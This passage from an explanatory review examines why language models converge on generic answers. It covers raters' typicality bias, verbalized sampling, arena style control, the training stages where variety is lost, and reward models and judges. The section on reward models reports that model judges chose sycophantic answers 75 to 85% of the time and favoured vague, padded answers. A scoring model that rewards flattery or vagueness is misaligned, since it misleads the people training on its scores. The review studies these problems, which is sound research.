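Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives an answer, since such a model has learned which wording is usual. They then treat the reward that an answer earns from raters as the sum of two parts:

reward = true quality + α × ln p(answer)

Here p(answer) is the base model's probability for the answer, given the question. The weight α is the strength of the typicality bias. If α is zero, only quality matters. If it is positive, the more probable of two equally good answers earns more. (The full equation has a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a question and cancels out.)

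Preference optimisation raises the average reward, with a penalty for moving far from the model's starting probabilities. A second weight, β, sets the strength of that penalty. By a standard result, the best compromise is

new probability ∝ p(answer) × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to one. Substituting the first equation for the reward, and using the fact that exp(k ln p) = pᵏ, gives

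new probability ∝ p(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

For equally good answers, the quality factor cancels out, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is greater than one whenever raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising these to the power of 2 gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the first answer a probability of 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69.

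| Typicality bias | Power | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| α equal to β | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| α four times β | 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power of 2 has the same effect on them as a temperature of 0.5 has on the probabilities of single tokens. Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. Skobelev and colleagues note that even a reward estimated perfectly from biased ratings still contains it.

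### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher base-model probability was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

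The researchers also checked four other preference collections with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability 54 to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they could not match these pairs for correctness, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones. In one collection, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

Even in the matched pairs, some of the apparent bias may be a preference for quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in how well they are organised and written. A base model would probably give the worse one a lower probability, and raters would be right to find it less helpful. The regression also had no term for length, so α may include a preference for longer answers if those have a higher average probability per token.

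A more serious problem is that the estimate and the equation use different units. The equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the regression used the average per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 200 in the total, so a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total. If β were 0.1, inserting 0.57 into the equation would give a power of 6.7, which turns a 60:40 split into 94:6. The converted weight gives a power of 1.03, which leaves the split almost unchanged. A power of 1.03 can still matter when long answers differ greatly in total probability, but the published estimate cannot be inserted directly into the equation to predict how much a model will collapse.

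The calculation also assumes that preference optimisation starts from the base model and that the answers are equally good. Developers usually start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the starting probabilities are not the base model's. The bias would still favour typical answers, but it would no longer combine with the starting probabilities into a single power. Answers are also rarely exactly equal in quality, and dividing by a small β magnifies small differences. With β at 0.1, a quality difference of 0.2 turns an even split into 88:12 without any typicality bias.

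The results therefore support a modest preference for typical text, but not the paper's stronger claim that this preference is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. In the paper's own test on poems, Zhang and colleagues measured diversity at several stages of training in one family of models, Tulu 3, using a score based on embedding similarity. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference optimisation. About 70% of the loss occurred before preference optimisation began, which suggests that something else contributes a lot.

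### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Even if the model gives its most likely reply, that reply must contain several jokes. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 10%, to get less common ones.

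When asked directly for a joke about cars five times, a model produced the same joke about a flat tyre and a fork in the road each time, but with verbalized sampling it produced five different jokes. Across poems, stories and jokes, embedding-based diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with this method as with direct requests. On the final poem test with Tulu 3, the method kept diversity at about 30%, roughly two thirds of the base model's level.

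Much of the gain may come from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and included plain lists in the comparison:

| Task | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to help on some tasks.

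*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage for verbalized sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones with an ordinary request for a full list, but 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities probably didn't cause the drop, because a similarly placed prompt that didn't ask for them covered 76.3%. Stated probabilities could be more useful where the frequency of each answer matters. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

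The method costs more time and tokens than asking for one answer, and it sometimes lowers the quality of smaller models' output.

### From votes to ratings

HelpSteer's raters scored answers for a dataset, but many preference judgements now come from public voting sites known as arenas. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site then turns the votes into a ranking, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s:

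probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a more readable scale:

rating = 1000 + 400 × s / ln 10

On this scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

A model can earn a high rating because voters like its layout. Style control tries to remove this effect by adding the differences in style between the two answers to the regression:

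log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

Each model uses more bold text in some answers than in others, so the regression can estimate how votes vary with bold text separately from each model's strength. Suppose that a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text raises the odds of winning by 19%, and that model A always uses that much more bold text than an otherwise equal model B. Model A will win 54% of the votes and lead by about 30 points in the ordinary ranking, but the two will be level in a ranking with style control.

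### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

Compar:IA is an arena run by the French government. The paper describing it, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

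| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The figures for formatting mostly shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. The regression cannot reliably separate the effects of features that usually appear together. The last figure for lists could easily be due to chance.

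Answers with more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, won more often. A simple theory of typicality bias does not easily explain this, because varied vocabulary is usually harder to predict. The measure may partly reflect technical and topic-specific words, in which case voters may have been rewarding answers that were more specific to the question. Names do not explain the whole effect, which was still 13.3% when Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words.

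Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the analysis of formatting alone, bold text raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 7.4% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

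### Does style control make rankings more accurate?

If formatting only misled voters, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't involve votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered the rank correlation with every one of them:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models compared | Correlation before | Correlation after |
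|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 |
| LiveBench | A mix of tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 |

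Most of the drops are small, and the confidence interval for each one includes zero. The seven drops are also not independent, because the benchmarks test many of the same models. The data do not establish that style control makes the ranking worse, but they provide no evidence that it makes the ranking a better guide to ability.

One explanation is that formatting partly reflects quality. A more capable model may organise its answers better, and readers may find organised answers more useful. In the Compar:IA data, models with higher ratings formatted more (correlation 0.60). If formatting does reflect quality, adjusting for it would remove some of the quality that the ranking is supposed to measure. The size of this effect cannot be estimated from the votes, because formatting and content varied together.

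The study also could not check the largest correction against benchmarks. Style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on the site's live ranking in July 2026, but the study had no matching score for it on the Epoch index. Agreement with LMArena, a larger voting site, rose slightly in all four comparisons after the formatting adjustment, but chance could again explain the increases. Even a real increase would show only that two groups of voters agree more once formatting is adjusted for.

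### Style and training in RSI Arena

Differences in style can account for much of the gap in human ratings between models trained from the same base model. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and visitors to an arena compared the assistants' answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

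Style control narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten models from 365 points to 208. The ordinary ratings imply that the best model would beat the worst in 89% of votes. That falls to 77% under style control, which estimates the result if both answers had the same style. In the ordinary ratings, NVIDIA's own assistant led the best agent-trained model by 21 points, but style control brought them level, at 1,094 and 1,095 points.

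As with Compar:IA, the adjustment did not bring human ratings closer to benchmarks, since their correlation with benchmark progress was 0.73 before and 0.72 after. Some of the length effect probably reflected real usefulness. A fifth of the answers from the lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were under 150 characters, which is often too short to explain anything.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. But length alone did not explain the ratings. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points on NVIDIA's assistant with almost no change in length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 without losing points. Changes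 in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores.

The estimates for individual style features are too uncertain to treat as fixed facts about what people like, because each round of ratings used only about a thousand votes. The coefficient for length was 0.17 in the first round, with an interval that included zero, and 0.39 in the second. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero.

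### Changing the length on purpose

An experiment can go further than a regression by changing the length of an answer and collecting new votes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, and the better version was almost always longer. They then regenerated the weaker work so that it was longer than the best work by about as much as it had previously been shorter. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original versions compared 300 of the new pairs.

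The lawyers preferred the better work 70.3% of the time, but only 43.7% of the time when the lengths were reversed and it became the shorter of the two. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, half of the 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 points, is the effect of length. That is about 66% (confidence interval 44% to 94%) of the better work's original 20.3-point lead over chance.

But reversing the lengths probably changed something else too. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and the lawyers may have been right to value it. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to add words without adding substance. Formatting is easier to test, because an arena could show the same text with bold and headers to some voters and without them to others. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such an experiment and suggest that, until someone runs it, arenas publish their raw and adjusted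 rankings side by side.

### Whose preferences?

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 English-language comparisons from Arena (formerly LMArena) and had a model judge score the accuracy of every answer. They found that voters valued accuracy most, but style still predicted votes after they accounted for accuracy.

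Voters also differed widely in how much they valued accuracy, length and features such as tables. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a service that picks the best of ten models' answers for each question. Against the single most popular model, the service was predicted to win 54% of votes when it picked based on the question alone and 65% when it also used data on the user's tastes. The models picked using that data had lower benchmark scores on average. An ordinary arena rating combines all these tastes into one number, so a model trained to raise that number will tend to give everyone tables, including people who dislike them.

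## Where in training answers converge

In the poem test by Zhang and colleagues, about 70% of the diversity that Tulu 3 lost had gone before the model began to learn from preferences. This suggests that raters' liking for familiar text does not fully explain why answers converge, since its effect should appear only once that stage begins.

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant cannot show which stage matters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this comparison for stories by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 and reports a large drop in variety of meaning, but all of post-training lies between the two models in each pair. Researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo and Tulu 3 models, whose post-training has three stages:

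1. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
3. Reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

Anyone can put the same questions to each checkpoint and see when the answers change. An effect of ratings should appear mainly at DPO.

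### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh gave these checkpoints each of the census's 96 prompts 20 times and scored the answers by surprisal against the pool of 105 models. A lower score means the answers are closer to those of other models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
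| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 92% of OLMo 3.1 32B's shift towards the other models' answers. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer rose from 23% to 54% during that stage, and DPO added only four percentage points. The model also repeated itself more after training, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. In Tulu 3, the stages after supervised fine-tuning moved the answers slightly away from those of the other models.

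The first step looks larger than it is, because a base model may continue the prompt instead of answering it, and the word the scoring program extracts from that continuation will probably look very unusual. Part of the drop from 5.88 to 2.44 therefore comes from the model learning to answer at all.

Parikh avoided this problem by reading the model's probabilities directly. For each category, he took the pool's six or so most common answers and checked which one the base model gave the highest probability. This was the modal answer in 56 to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the modal answer's share of the probability among those candidates from 44% to 58%. The test covers only answers that were already popular, so it does not show that a base model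 gives "oak" a higher probability than every other tree.

"Serendipity" is an exception. When asked to pick a word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 valid answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it chose the word 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of those, the model calls an imaginary tool that returns a random word, most often "serendipity". DPO then cut the rate to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%, so this model's training does not explain why "serendipity" made up 46% of answers in the census.

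### Favourites in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn to converge during pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, and that post-training only reveals or strengthens the tendency. They gave base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got fairly varied endings. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's metaphors used a river, while 85% of OLMo 3 7B's and 76% of Qwen3 8B's used a thief. On other topics, the most common image was less dominant. For nostalgia, Qwen3's was a ghost, at 16%.

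These favourites depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of the metaphors for time used a river. When it gave three less conventional ones, only 27% did, and 71% used neither a river nor a thief. The base models' pre-training data may also have included chatbot conversations, which Fortier and colleagues suggest could explain why Qwen3 converges with so little prompting. If so, some of the convergence in base models could come from earlier assistants.

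Fortier and colleagues then tested what supervised fine-tuning can add by training the Llama base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or images under study. This was enough to make the model favour one image for most topics. When training updated all the model's weights, 57% of its metaphors for time used a river. Adding one river metaphor for time to the training data raised this to 90%, but adding one that compared time to a sandwich produced no sandwich metaphors.

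The paper concludes that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in a training set of about a thousand examples were enough to teach it to the model. Training on unusual metaphors also seems to have made the model use its favourites less, although it didn't copy the new ones. After the model saw one food metaphor per topic, the river's share for time fell from 57% to 39%, and the photograph's share for nostalgia fell from 79% to 32%. Some of this could be chance variation between training runs, but it is a reason to keep testing more varied fine-tuning data, even though the paper suggests such data may not help much.

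A base model may have several sets of favourite answers, and fine-tuning may select one of them. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested this on 15 random choices, such as a die roll or a digit, using OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. They started each answer with one of 100 openings, from playful to formal. The base models' favourites changed with the opening, so 7 might be the most common digit after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening hardly mattered, and the answers closely matched the base model's distribution for one of the openings. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated the answers on that distribution's most common options.

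The researchers picked the matching distribution afterwards because it was the closest of 100, so a fairly good match was likely. The loss of sensitivity to the opening does not depend on that choice and is the stronger result.

### Why studies disagree about the stage

Liu concluded that DPO drives the collapse and that supervised fine-tuning largely preserves variety. The evidence came mainly from Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, and from counting how many of 200 questions had all ten sampled answers fall into one group. The count was zero for the base model, three (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and eight (4.0%) after DPO.

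Much of the disagreement comes from this measure, which ignores any narrowing that leaves at least two groups. The average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. Liu's better evidence for DPO is token entropy, which fell by 10% at supervised fine-tuning and by a further 26% at DPO. But token entropy can fall without a model's answers becoming less varied. Liu could not locate the change in Qwen3-14B, which repeated itself far more than Zephyr, because there is no public checkpoint between the base model and the assistant.

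The training data matter too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories. They measured variety as the average cosine distance between 16 answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
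|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the answers of just two reasoning models, which probably explains its steep early loss. Instruct learned from a broader mix and lost more at DPO. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the already collapsed Think model. Instruct's −38 is the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery.

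RL-Zero is a set of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their results show that reinforcement learning need not remove much variety, but their answers also improved much less. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Some of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% remained on one of the coding tests.

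The training stage that most affects convergence depends on the task and measure, even for one model. With one-word answers, DPO made Tulu 3 8B's answers slightly less similar to those of other models. With short factual answers, Liu found that the model's average number of answer groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at supervised fine-tuning, then recovered to 9.31 by the end of training. With the open-ended requests from the Hivemind experiments, Fortier and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity of its answers rose from 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.80 after DPO.

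OLMo 3 7B's answers converged substantially during supervised fine-tuning, although Fortier and colleagues describe the changes after that stage as modest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to one prompt typically have a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. By that rough standard, Tulu 3 showed little sign of convergence on open-ended requests until DPO. OLMo 3 7B had already reached 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning and rose only to 0.82 with DPO.

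One possible explanation is that DPO changes how a model writes more than which example it chooses. That would hardly affect one-word answers, but shared formatting or phrasing could raise the cosine similarity between long ones even if the ideas stayed as varied as before. Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can even move in opposite directions. In the Think model's stories, Karouzos and colleagues found that a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

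### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

OLMo 3's developers also published its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the stock stories about Elias and the lighthouse. They found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and only 3,053 of them, less than 4%, contained any of the 11 stock words. The share was higher in the later stages:

| Stage | Stories | Stories with a stock word |
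|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Models would not produce this pattern if they used names only as often as the training data does. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in stories written by OLMo and three other current models, but about 53 times per million in the post-training stories and even less often in the pre-training data.

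The higher share at DPO fits the idea that preferences favour these stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected stories, the preferences do not favour them. Hamilton and Mimno suspect instead that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. Nobody has tested this by removing the 3,053 stories and training the model again.

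Stock grammar seems to arise earlier in training than stock names. When Shaib and colleagues traced the sentence templates of an older OLMo model, they found 75% of them in its pre-training data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences.

### How much raters explain

Models can converge even when training uses no ratings. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on teachers' comments, the fine-tuning exaggerated the teachers' habit of asking questions. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the model's comments, compared with 27% of the teachers'. Skobelev and colleagues largely avoided this convergence by fine-tuning models on enough human answers, which brought them close to human levels of variety.

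Preferences can still add to the convergence. OLMo 3 Instruct lost much of its remaining variety at DPO, and Tulu 3's long answers became more alike. The typicality equation predicts roughly this, because it makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely. But saying that preferences add to convergence is a weaker claim than saying that raters are its fundamental cause.

Comparing the checkpoints also separates the effect of raters from other causes less cleanly than the test assumes. Many of the example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3 Instruct came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had already been through preference training, so Instruct could pick up raters' tastes during supervised fine-tuning. GPT models rather than people judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so a loss of variety at DPO may not reflect human taste. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune a base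 model only on answers written by people, then train it only on human ratings, and measure variety after each step.

All of this applies to closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini only by analogy, as Parikh acknowledges, because their developers do not publish checkpoints from each stage. The analogy is loose, since training recipes differ a lot even within one company. In the census, DeepSeek V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and the later V3.2 scored 3.23, although both descend from the same base model. Much of that gap came from V3.2 sampling more widely, but when Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the models still differed, scoring 1.48 and 2.03 bits respectively.

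## How reward models and model judges score generic answers

Reward models and model judges now do much of the scoring that people once did. If they score generic answers higher than people do, training a model on their scores will make its answers more generic than users want, and a benchmark that uses a model judge may show the change as an improvement.

### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing the scores of ordinary answers can't isolate a scorer's tastes, because a vague answer may also be longer or less accurate than its rival. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made pairs of answers that were meant to differ in only one feature. They tested five features, with 100 questions for each:

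- Length: more words without more substance.
- Structure: lists and similar formatting.
- Jargon: technical terms that the answer doesn't need.
- Sycophancy: agreement with the user's opinion.
- Vagueness: many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

To make a pair of answers that differed in vagueness, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to be vaguer, and then rewrote the vague version to be more concrete. The scorers compared only the two rewrites, so any side effect of rewriting, such as a smoother style, should appear in both and cancel out.

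Three people also compared each pair, and their majority choice was the human verdict. The researchers then calculated how often a scorer chose the answer with more of the feature, and how often its choice differed from the human verdict, which they call the miscalibration rate. A scorer that chose at random would have a miscalibration rate of about 50%, whatever people preferred.

These are the results for four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences:

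| Feature | Reward models chose the answer with more of it | People chose it | Reward models and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Above 50% |

On vagueness and jargon, the reward models agreed with people no better than chance. They chose jargon more than twice as often as people did, though they did not favour it overall. Structure was the only feature on which they mostly agreed with people.

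Three model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also chose vague answers more often than people did. They disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They chose the sycophantic answer 75 to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

The human verdicts on length and sycophancy are a weak standard, and no scorer could match them closely, because people hardly agreed with one another. The researchers scored a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people who voted at random and never declared a tie would average 75%. The actual averages were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy.

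### Broad answers and deep ones

Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They had the expertise for the questions, which were mostly about research on language technology, but they also knew what the study was testing and could probably recognise the vague answer.

One question was about how researchers have studied getting chatbots to ask clarification questions when a request is ambiguous. The more specific answer explains that developers can train models such as BERT and GPT on ambiguous dialogues, and that a system may need to recognise whether the user should add information, resolve an ambiguity or confirm something. The vague answer has eight headings, including "Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little information under any of them. People preferred the specific answer, but the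 reward model gave the vague one a higher score.

The vague answer is also generic. Replace "clarification questions" with "machine translation" and most of it would still fit.

But the pair differs in more than vagueness. The vague answer has headings and the specific one is continuous prose, and these reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time when structure was the feature under test. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for headings. GPT-4o was also instructed to touch on a wider range of topics in the vague version and to expand on the most relevant one in the specific version. A scorer that rewards coverage would choose the vague version even if it did not reward vagueness itself. A cleaner test would keep the topics and layout fixed and remove only the details.

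The origin of the preference is also unclear. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for it in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. People chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Reward models could have learned and exaggerated these preferences. The researchers do not single out a similar imbalance for vagueness.

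### Training the preference away

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. They made 1,000 such pairs for vagueness. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
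|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the change in disagreement could easily be due to chance. Disagreement may have risen for structure and sycophancy because the reward models had not favoured them more than people did, so a penalty could only move the models' choices away from human ones. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

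The test was fairly easy, however, because GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the training and test pairs, following the same instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. The study does not show whether they would also mark down vague answers that other models write without being told to be vague, which is what matters in training.

### Newer judges and specific content

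Evidence from newer judges suggests the opposite. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring differences between the embeddings of the two answers, rather than choosing features in advance. GPT-5.1 then described each difference in words.

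One of these differences is whether an answer discusses concrete structures and measurable processes or stresses flexibility and uncertainty. After adjustment for length, all three judges favoured the concrete answers, while people slightly favoured the flexible ones.

This does not establish that newer judges no longer favour vague answers, because an answer can acknowledge uncertainty and still be specific. The study also left out questions with an objectively correct answer, while the vagueness test used mostly scientific questions, where detail is easier to value. Giving the original vague and specific pairs to newer judges would test this more directly.

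The judges agreed with people on 68 to 70.5% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. If each judge's disagreements with people were independent, two judges would agree on only about 58% of pairs. The judges must therefore disagree with people on many of the same pairs, so replacing one judge with another may not remove a bias. The judges may be right about some of these pairs, though, because individual voters make mistakes that several judges could avoid.

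Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, measured how much of an answer's content is missing from its rival, which is closer to originality. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, and had four models judge the same pairs. They used a text-encoding model to estimate how much of each answer the other covered. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead in unique content, or in length, was one standard deviation larger.

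| Who chose | More unique content | More length |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +4.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11.3 points | +10.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +13.5 points | +11.1 points |
| Qwen3 30B | +18.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +9.2 points | 0.0 points |

Unique content was therefore more strongly associated with the judges' choices than with the researchers', although the confidence intervals for Skywork and the researchers overlap. In a second set of just 169 comparisons, Qwen was the only judge that clearly favoured unique content. Hou and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so something else about the answers may have driven the choices.

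"Unique" here means only that the one competing answer lacks the content, so this result doesn't show that judges dislike generic answers. An answer that makes commonplace remarks on eight topics will contain plenty that is missing from an answer about one of them. A preference for breadth could explain both this result and the preference for vague answers. To find out whether judges reward originality, researchers would have to compare each answer with a large pool of other answers to the same question.

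### Creative and formulaic writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether scorers can tell original creative writing from formulaic writing. Its benchmark contains 1,800 pairs of texts written by 20 models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Trained annotators rated the texts from 0 to 3, giving 3 to creative texts, 2 to competent but predictable ones, and 1 to those that followed a rigid template. The researchers removed texts with factual or grammatical faults and kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. The typical English pair contains one creative text and one predictable text.

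On average, fourteen model judges chose the text the annotators preferred 53.9% of the time, and four reward models that output only a score did so 52.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

An average so close to 50% shows that the scorers mostly failed to reward creativity. It does not show that they preferred formulaic text, since a scorer with that preference would fall well below 50%. A few did so in Chinese, where OpenAI's o3 chose the annotators' favourite in only 42.0% of pairs. Some judges scored above the average, such as ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, which reached 68.7% in English.

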